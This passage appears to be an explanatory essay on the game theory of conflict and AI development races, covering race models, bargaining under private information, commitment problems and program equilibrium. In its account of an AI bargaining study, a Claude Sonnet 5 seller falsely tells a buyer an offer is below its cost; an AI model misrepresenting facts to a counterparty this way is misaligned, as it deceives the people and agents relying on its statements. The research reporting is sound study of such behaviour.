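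In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* · *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* · *s* · *e*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

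Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No one's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
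| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually doesn't either, but it can when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to cut corners.

Teams can be more likely to cause a disaster when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A team that knows everyone's capability takes risks when a rival is close behind. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.25, and so has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, however, the risk of disaster is 67% if they know each other's capabilities and 78% if they know only their own.

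### Objections to the race model

In the model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Races are usually safer when a lead matters less, because cutting corners gains less. In one of the paper's examples, knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer unless a lead of 0.1 in the score gives more than about a 65% chance of winning. In the missile race of the 1950s, one of the paper's historical cases, the United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union and rushed to catch up. By 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviets had only 4.

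A more basic objection is that the teams in the model cannot decide to stop, so someone always builds the AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that option. It assigns a value of 0 to nobody building, *W* to winning, and −*D* to disaster. If your rival has stopped, building alone is worthwhile only when the probability of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. An agreement then depends more on assuring each side that the other will hold back than on punishing violations. One reader replied that leaders who expect advanced AI to save them from aging may value winning much more than the essay supposes, which would raise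 the threshold.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that differ in strength. If both fear a catastrophe enough, pausing is in each one's interest. But in some cases the leader prefers to pause while the weaker state races on, because the leader's caution gives the weaker state a chance to overtake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a state that assumes a race is inevitable may help cause it. These arguments show that the prisoner's dilemma isn't the only possible description of an AI race, and whether it is the right one depends on how likely, and how bad, decision-makers think a disaster would be.

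Firms may race toward a goal even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and beyond a certain number of firms, they all race despite the expected loss.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs and raises the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff, extends this to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition to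 match, so these numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The comparison between the causes of racing is more informative. Labs race partly to win the prize and partly because each bears only some of the risk it creates. The prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

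There is some experimental evidence that rivals copy one another's risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe step of length 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Each unsafe choice earned more immediately but raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the researchers' main prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. People were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence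 about disasters that everyone shares.

Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose its safety level once, with no chance to respond to the others. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other as they advance. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they race only up to a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster is certain. They are sure to do so if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

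In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development while safety research catches up. They race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either can be an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

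## Why does hidden information lead to conflict?

In the original 100-point example, A can demand up to 80 without starting a fight because it knows exactly how much B would lose by fighting. Real parties usually have to guess. When one party has private information, meaning it knows something about its strength, potential losses or values that the others do not, even a sensible demand can lead to a fight.

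### A better deal or a safer one

Suppose A still has a 60% chance of winning and would still lose 10 points by fighting, but B would now lose either 30 points (if it is weak) or 5 (if it is tough). B knows which it is, and A does not. Fighting is worth 40 − 30 = 10 points to a weak B, so it would let A have up to 90. Fighting is worth 40 − 5 = 35 points to a tough B, so it would let A have no more than 65.

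If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, only 65 and 90 are worth considering. Any demand between them carries the same risk as 90 and gives A less if accepted.

| | B is weak | B is tough | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands 65** | Deal: A 65, B 35 | Deal: A 65, B 35 | A 65, B 35 |
| **A demands 90** | Deal: A 90, B 10 | Fight: A 50, B 35 | A 70, B 22.5 |

If *w* is the probability that B is weak, demanding 90 gives A an average of 90*w* + 50(1 − *w*), or 50 + 40*w*. This is more than 65 when *w* is above 0.375. At *w* = 0.5, A demands 90 and half of all encounters end in a fight. Each fight destroys 15 points, so the expected waste is 7.5 points per encounter. A gains 5 points on average by taking the gamble, and B loses 12.5.

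A party that has more to lose from fighting is more careful. If A would lose 30 points in a fight instead of 10, A would demand 90 only when the chance that the other party was weak was above about 58%.

Fearon used a model of this kind to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the model, A and B agree exactly on the odds of winning, but they fight because A does not know how much B minds fighting.

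Once B has refused 90, A knows that B is tough, so A would like to offer the safer deal. But a weak B that expects a second offer will also refuse the first. The trade-off is therefore clearest when A can make only one demand. Some models in which the parties exchange several offers have equilibria without this trade-off.

### Why talk is not enough

A can't learn how much B minds fighting just by asking. Fearon added a step to his model in which B can make any claim, without penalty, before A chooses its demand. Suppose A asked for 65 from any B that claimed to be tough and 90 from any other. A weak B would also claim to be tough, because doing so would gain it 25 points. A would learn nothing from the claim and would ignore it, so the risk of a fight would be the same as before.

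Fearon's main historical case is July 1914. Germany's leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the Germans expected Russia to talk that way whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

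Parties also have reasons to hide information. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, and by then it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

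Talk alone can be credible in other circumstances. Parties who deal with each other often can build a reputation for honesty. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, showed that talk can also be credible when states negotiate over two issues at once. A state that insists on a port and shows less interest in a railway may lose the railway, so it has a reason not to exaggerate how much it wants the port. In Trager's model, talk alone can greatly change what the other side believes, and can sometimes even convince it with certainty that a state will fight unless it gets its way on both issues.

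### Costly signals

B can make a claim more believable by doing something that a weak B would not want to copy. States do this by building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad, or making public promises that their leaders would be punished at home for breaking.

In the version where A makes a single demand, a tough B gains nothing by signaling that it is tough, because it gets 35 whatever A believes. Suppose instead that once A thinks it knows B's cost, it splits the gains from peace evenly with B. A tough B then gets 42.5 and a weak B gets 30, so a weak B would gain 12.5 by convincing A that it is tough.

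Simply burning money would not tell them apart. B would have to burn more than 12.5 to put off a weak imitator, but a tough B can get 35 by fighting, so the better terms are worth only 7.5 to it. Mobilizing troops can work because it creates a risk of war, and a tough B minds war less. Suppose mobilization starts a war 40% of the time and otherwise convinces A that B is tough:

| | Mobilizes | Does not mobilize |
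|---|---|---|
| **Tough B** | 39.5 | 35 (refuses A's offer of 30 and fights) |
| **Weak B** | 29.5 | 30 (accepts A's offer) |

Only a tough B mobilizes, so A can believe the signal. If B is equally likely to be weak or tough, war now breaks out in 20% of encounters. Without the signal, A would have offered 30 to everyone and fought every tough B, so war would have broken out in 50% of encounters.

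Signals can also make war more likely. If B is tough with probability 0.7, A would rather offer every B 42.5 than risk so many fights, so there is no war. But once A treats a failure to mobilize as a sign of weakness, every tough B has to mobilize, and 28% of encounters end in war. Fearon concluded that costly signals do not generally remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may increase it.

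### Disagreement about the odds

A and B may also fight because each is too confident of winning. In the original example, if A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks A has a 45% chance, A will not accept less than 70 and B will not concede more than 65.

According to Fearon, such a disagreement can have three causes. Leaders may believe what they want to believe, which was Blainey's explanation. Competent analysts may also draw different conclusions from the same facts, because war is complicated. Or one side may know something the other does not, such as the quality of its troops or what an ally has promised.

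Strictly speaking, fully rational agents can disagree about who would win a conflict only if they have private information. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that rational agents who have the same information should reach the same probabilities. Robert Aumann further concluded that rational agents cannot go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge between them, because each should treat the other's confidence as evidence. If A is sure of winning and learns that B is equally sure, A should consider that B may know something A doesn't.

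The cause of a disagreement determines what could help resolve it. If B knows something A doesn't, showing it to A may be enough. But another report may not help if A and B have read the same reports and disagree about what they mean.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew much more than Russia did about how its own untested army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to, but the Tsar's government saw no need to concede anything to a country it considered weaker. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by announcing how good its army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe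 the claim.

### A limit on every procedure

So far, A and B have bargained under simple rules. They might do better under other rules, such as sealed bids or a neutral mediator, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that there is a limit to what any set of rules, which economists call a mechanism, can achieve.

Their theorem concerns a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value, where neither knows in advance whether the value exceeds the cost. If both act in their own interest, no mechanism can meet all of these conditions:

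- The trade happens whenever the value exceeds the cost, and never otherwise.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

Suppose a buyer reports its value for a good and a seller reports its cost, and they trade whenever the reported value is higher. If the price depends on the buyer's report, the buyer will understate its value. Charging the buyer only the seller's cost prevents this, because the buyer's report then affects whether they trade but not what the buyer pays. For the same reason, the seller has to receive the buyer's full value. If the value is 60 and the cost is 45, the buyer pays 45 and the seller receives 60, so someone else has to provide the missing 15. An entry fee can't cover the shortfall, because a buyer whose value is close to the bottom of the range expects to gain almost nothing from trading and would stay away.

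How much is lost depends on what the parties believe about each other. In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In one of the simplest mechanisms, which Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied, the buyer and seller submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no mechanism does better in this example.

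In the best equilibrium, the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 8.3, and the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25. A buyer with a value of 60 offers 48.3, and a seller with a cost of 45 asks for 55. They don't trade, although any price between 45 and 60 would have left both better off.

The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, a quarter of the range. This rules out 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable ones, so the parties still capture about 84% of the possible gains. Private information can prevent many deals while destroying a much smaller share of the total value.

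The theorem applies only when it is uncertain whether a deal would produce any gain, a condition that *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes when restating it. If every possible value were above 60 and every possible cost below 40, a fixed price of 50 would always work. The dispute between A and B is similar when B's cost is unknown, because both types of B would accept a split of 65 to 35. An outsider who could impose that split would prevent every fight. A fights because it hopes for more, even though a safe deal exists. If A's minimum were also secret and might be above 65, no fixed split would be safe for every combination of A and B types.

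### When secrets come out by themselves

The theorem assumes that the parties can make claims but cannot prove them. If B can prove its cost, for example by admitting inspectors, that cost may become known even if no one demands proof.

Suppose B's cost of fighting could be 5, 10, 20 or 30, and A again splits the gains evenly with a B whose cost it knows. If B's cost is 5, it gets the best terms by proving it. A then knows that a silent B has a cost of at least 10, so a B with a cost of 10 also does best to prove it. The same reasoning then applies to a B with a cost of 20. Only a B with a cost of 30 has nothing to gain from proof, so A can infer that a silent B has a cost of 30. Economists call this process unravelling, and it makes all the information public even though nobody can force B to disclose anything.

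Unravelling prevents fights caused by ignorance, but it can leave the party with the secret much worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. If the attacker can't tell which kind of defender it faces, its best choice is a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2.

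Now add an AI adviser that wants to help the defender and can publicly prove when the defender is strong. It does so whenever the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker gains only 1 on average, so their combined payoff falls. The defender would be better off if the adviser could commit to staying silent, but the adviser has a reason to speak whenever the defender is strong.

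*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the informed party would rather keep its information private. An employer who learns the lowest wage a worker would accept can offer exactly that wage. In some equilibria of such games, the worker does worse than if they could not prove anything.

Unravelling can also fail, and then the danger of a fight remains. If A does not know whether B can prove its strength, B's silence is not a clear sign of weakness. Proving strength may also take a lot of resources or reveal something else that B needs to hide.

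*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates this last problem with a country that has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who measure the country's strength will also find the weak point. In the 100-point example, suppose A would gain 4 points and B would lose 10 if A made a surprise attack on the right place, while A would lose 8 if it attacked the wrong place. A would not attack blindly, because it would lose 2 points on average. But if a tough B admits inspectors, it gets 42.5 from the deal and then loses 10 to the attack, which leaves 32.5. B would get 35 by fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out.

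If B could show its strength without revealing its weak point, it would, and the problem would disappear. Technology firms may face the same problem when they can't prove their capabilities without revealing the secret design behind them. AI agents may face it too, if proving one fact requires handing over their entire code.

Competitors may also stay silent when disclosure would cost nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a contest, first analyzed by Kovenock, Morath and Münster, in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, whether they win or lose. Each firm privately values the prize at some amount between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and each bids half the square of that value. On average, they spend a total of one-third on a prize worth two-thirds to the winner, so the bidding uses up half the prize's value. If they had shared their values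 and let the firm that valued the prize more win with a token bid, they would have kept almost all of that value.

### Disclosure with conditions

The country with a weak point would admit inspectors if it could be sure of a good offer and no surprise attack. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyzes agents who can make this kind of arrangement.

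Each agent submits a device, such as a computer program, that examines the other agents' devices and then decides what to disclose and how to act. In the 100-point example, B's device would admit inspectors only if A's device was bound to give 42.5 points to a tough B and leave the weak point alone. If both agents submit the agreed devices, B discloses its cost and they settle without a fight. If one agent submits a different device, the other's device reveals nothing and punishes that agent.

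DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome in equilibrium, including any efficient one, as long as each agent expects at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to parties who can lie about their values, and here an agent can withhold the truth but can't fake it. For example, a buyer with a value of 60 and a seller with a cost of 45 could show each other these numbers and trade at 52.5.

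If each program waits to see what the other will do, the two could wait forever. Each could instead cooperate only with an exact copy of the agreed code, but then it would refuse to cooperate with a program that behaved identically but was written differently. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes early constructions of this kind as brittle for that reason. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead have each program simulate the other, but with a small probability *ε* disclose and cooperate without checking, so that the programs don't simulate each other forever. A cheat can gain from this, but by at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff for *ε* = 0.01.

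The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Agents can verify what the others disclose.
- They can bind themselves in advance, and can check that the device they have inspected is the one that will really act.
- They start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is.
- They share a source of random numbers that none of them can manipulate.

DiGiovanni and Clifton state that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. Inspecting a program may also reveal its owner's secrets before the owner has agreed to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private data separate from the decision-making code, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that erases itself if a copy tries to pass on anything it shouldn't. People disagree about how well such methods could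 work between advanced AI systems.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that an efficient equilibrium exists. Wasteful equilibria exist too, and agents who aim for different fair divisions may punish each other.

### How AI agents use information

In bargaining theory, an agent that learns more about its counterpart can find better deals but can also demand a larger share. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested the net effect in ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They told each agent to pursue only its own gain and usually paired it with copies of the same model. They varied only what the agents knew about one another.

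The experiments used three settings. In trade, two agents with different stocks of goods exchanged up to eight messages to agree on a swap. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of one item. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price, and the experimenters matched the buyers' highest prices with the sellers' lowest prices.

In each setting, the agents had one of three levels of information. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values. Under full disclosure, it knew everyone's exact values. At the middle level, which Erdogan and colleagues call coarse, it had partial information. For example, a trader learned which goods its counterpart preferred but not by how much, and a bargainer learned only whether some price would benefit both sides.

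Moving from coarse to full information had opposite effects on different models. The figures below are percentages of the largest possible joint gain:

| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trade, ten goods | GPT-5.1 | 63.8 | 80.4 |
| Auctions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
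| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

In two-good trade, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best swap with coarse information, so exact values could mainly help them claim a larger share. When the second agent had more room to profit at the other's expense, GPT-6 Sol made more than twice as many counteroffers that raised its own gain while shrinking the total. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had been missing good swaps, and exact values helped them find better ones. With ten goods, all the models found it harder to find good swaps. Full information helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol.

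Full disclosure did the clearest harm in the auctions, where it lowered joint gains for every model but Gemini 3.7 Flash, nine of the ten tested. The prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have captured over 99% of the possible gains. But when they knew the exact values, every model's sellers asked for more and nearly every model's buyers offered less. A buyer with a value of 80 and a seller with a cost of 40 may both see that they have 40 points to share, yet fail to trade because the buyer offers 50 and the seller asks for 70. The agents had no second round in which to revise their prices. In the markets with the most to gain from each trade, nine models completed fewer trades under full disclosure.

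In bargaining, every completed sale produces the full joint gain, so the total depends only on how often the agents agree. Full disclosure could raise the agreement rate while making the deals very unequal. With four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average equality score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, where 1 is an equal split. When only one offer was possible, fully informed GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. This is close to the theory's prediction for a single take-it-or-leave-it demand between parties with no secrets.

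Some agents also misrepresented their private information. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and wrote in its private notes that an offer of 25 would be profitable. It told the GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer's notes show that it then raised its estimate of the seller's cost. The buyer's own value was 26.6, so its final offer was 26. The seller refused, and both left with nothing. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this one case doesn't establish an intent to deceive.

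Talking helped in trade, where both agents gain from learning which goods to swap. Extending conversations from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's joint gains by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by just 2.8 points when they also knew each other's.

These were small, artificial markets, and the models ran at a low reasoning setting. The margins of error account for differences between markets, but not for variation in a model's answers when it faces the same market again. The auction result is more robust than most, because it also appeared in all six pairings of different models that the researchers tried, with losses of 4.9 to 14.6 points.

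Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, another copy of the model with instructions to maximize the total gain. It proposed one swap, which both agents had to accept. With exact values, the four models tested this way came close to the maximum. With less information, the mediator did worse than agents who negotiated directly, because it could not ask them questions. The mediator's goal, rules and information all differed from the negotiators', so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from keeping exact values from the negotiators and how much came from instructing the mediator to maximize the total.

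## Why can the parties not simply promise to keep a deal?

After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do and how much it will endure, yet many wars continue. Powell cites Fearon's finding that of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Better information can even make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain made a series of concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It went to war after it had become confident that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy him.

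Parties who know everything relevant about each other may still fight if they can't make commitments, so private information can't be the whole explanation for conflict. A commitment is a binding restriction on a party's own future actions that others can believe.

### When power is about to shift

Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 100 points in each of two periods. A would win a fight with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second, because B is growing stronger. Each side loses 10 points in a fight, and the winner takes the prize in every remaining period. Both sides know all this.

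If A fights at once, it can expect 80% of 200 points, minus 10, which is 150. If it waits, it can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second, B could expect 70 − 10 = 60 points from a fight, so B would let A have no more than 40. Peace is therefore worth at most 140 to A, so A attacks.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| The best peace for A that B would keep | 140 | 60 | 200 |
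| A gets 100 now and 60 later | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both sides would prefer the last row to war. But once the second period arrived, B would get 40 by keeping its promise and 60 by fighting, so it would demand better terms. A can foresee this. B ends up with 30 points instead of 40 because it can't stop its future self from using its strength.

A attacks because it would otherwise give in to B's demands in the second period without a fight, not because it expects B to attack later. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. The United States had no reason to fear an Iraqi invasion, but an Iraq that controlled much more of the world's oil could have demanded a great deal from countries that needed the oil.

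The historian A. J. P. Taylor believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from growing stronger. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger, so the promise would not have been believable. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

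B could avoid the war by giving up some of its new strength. If B disarmed enough to leave A with a 0.5 chance of winning in the second period, B could expect only 40 from a fight, so it would let A have up to 60. Peace would then be worth up to 160 to A. Fearon sees a similar logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make gains too. But disarmament reassures A only if B can't quickly rearm.

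### How large a shift is too large

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. Let *V* be the value of everything the parties have to divide from now on, and let *M*ₐ and *M*ᵦ be what A and B can each expect if they fight now. Let *M*ᵦ′ be what B can expect from a fight in the next period, and let *δ* be the weight the parties give to the next period compared with this one. B will never accept less than *M*ᵦ′ once that period arrives, so the most A can get from peace is *V* − *δM*ᵦ′. A prefers war if *M*ₐ is greater than that, which is the same as

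*δM*ᵦ′ − *M*ᵦ > *V* − (*M*ₐ + *M*ᵦ)

The left side is the growth in what B can get by force, and the right side is the value a fight would destroy. In the example, with *δ* = 1, what B can get by force grows by 30, from 30 to 60, while a fight would destroy only 20.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose another period, also worth 100 points, comes between the original two, and A's chance of winning in it is 0.65. Fighting at the start is now worth 230 points to A. But B would let A have the whole prize in the first two periods and 40 points in the last, for a total of 240. A's chance still falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but slowly enough for peace to be possible.

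Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. A shift of power inside a country can also cause a war with another country. Suppose countries A and B could fight over a prize worth 100 points, A would win with probability 0.625, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both countries would do better with any deal that gives A between 50 and 70.

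Now suppose A's governing party gets 80% of the country's share if it stays in power and 20% if it loses power. Victory in war would keep it in power, while peace gives it only an even chance of staying. War is worth 40 to the party, and peace is worth half of whatever A gets, so the party would need a deal that gives A at least 80, which is more than B will concede. The opposition would be better off at peace and could offer to give the governing party more than 20% if it came to power, but it has no way to commit to that.

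### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrates another commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to walk away. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because someone who has been shot can't retaliate.

In the 100-point example with a single prize, A wins with probability 0.6, and fighting costs A 10 points and B 20. Suppose that attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A now expects 60 points from a surprise attack, so it won't accept less. B expects 30, so it won't concede more than 70. A's share in a stable deal must now be between 60 and 70, rather than between 50 and 80. If attacking first adds 20 percentage points, A insists on at least 70 and B concedes at most 60, so no stable deal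 remains. Both would still do better with a 65–35 split than with a fight without surprise, but each would be tempted to break the deal by attacking first.

According to Powell, this is another shift in power. With a first-strike advantage of 20 percentage points, A has an 80% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if B does. If A negotiates instead, it gives B the chance to strike first.

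Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 greatly overestimated this advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it is more likely to make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals to choose from. Some advantages for attackers do not create a commitment problem. If attackers suffer smaller losses than defenders, the range of acceptable deals narrows, but some stable deals remain. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

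### Concessions that change the odds

A concession can shift power if the thing conceded has military value. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

Fearon later showed that this danger arises only when the odds of winning a war jump suddenly, for example when a mountain pass changes hands. If each small piece of territory changes the odds only slightly, the stronger side can take one piece at a time, and the weaker side will give way each time rather than fight. Powell found that the jump usually has to be large. If a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits in dispute, the pass would have to change the odds by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain, and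 Powell considers a jump that large less plausible than a small one.

### When the loser of a lottery can still fight

Powell's solution for indivisible prizes is a lottery with the same odds as a fight, but it works only if the loser accepts the result. In the single-prize example, the loser of the lottery gets nothing, while fighting is worth an expected 50 to A and 20 to B. Whoever loses has a reason to fight, so the lottery doesn't settle the dispute.

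Powell compares this to arbitration. Two firms can save legal fees by letting an arbitrator decide their dispute, but only if the loser can't then go to court. Without a court or an army to enforce the draw, the loser will accept it only if holding the prize makes the winner very hard to dislodge. If A lost, it would have to expect less than a 10% chance of winning the prize back. If B lost, it would have to expect less than a 20% chance.

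Some scholars argue that people come to see holy places and homelands as indivisible during the dispute. Powell accepts that this may make bargaining harder, but he does not accept that it explains war.

Laboratory experiments provide some evidence that commitment problems cause conflict. The political scientist Kai Quek designed experiments to separate their effect from that of private information. Conflict was much more common when players faced a commitment problem. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference.

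### Promises with conditions

Binding promises aren't enough if they are unconditional. In the prisoner's dilemma with the two caps, suppose Bill binds himself to give his cap to Rose. Rose then does best to keep her own and have both. Bill needs a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other party has committed to. He could bind himself to give his cap only if Rose is bound to give hers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one is not. An ordinary contract works similarly, since neither signature has any effect without the other.

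Conditional promises can contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the action that results from it.

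For example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards tough ones. If the lawyers know each other's types and the payoffs are those of the cap game, each spouse gets 2 when both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets only 1, because the other lawyer becomes aggressive too. Hiring flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, even though the couple will face each other only once.

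### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can do the work of these lawyers. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Suppose Bill and Rose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, give the cap. Otherwise, keep it." The programs match, so both give and each player gets 2. If Rose submits any other program, Bill's program keeps his cap, and Rose gets at most 1.

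Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in other games if the shared program punishes anyone who submits a different one, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure devices do. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. The original folk theorem was about repeated games, where the threat of future punishment keeps players cooperative. Programs can achieve the same cooperation in a single round.

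Tennenholtz's theorem covers only outcomes that the players can reach by choosing or randomizing independently. This can leave them far from the Pareto frontier, as in a game from Kalai and colleagues:

| | B fights | B gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A gives up** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

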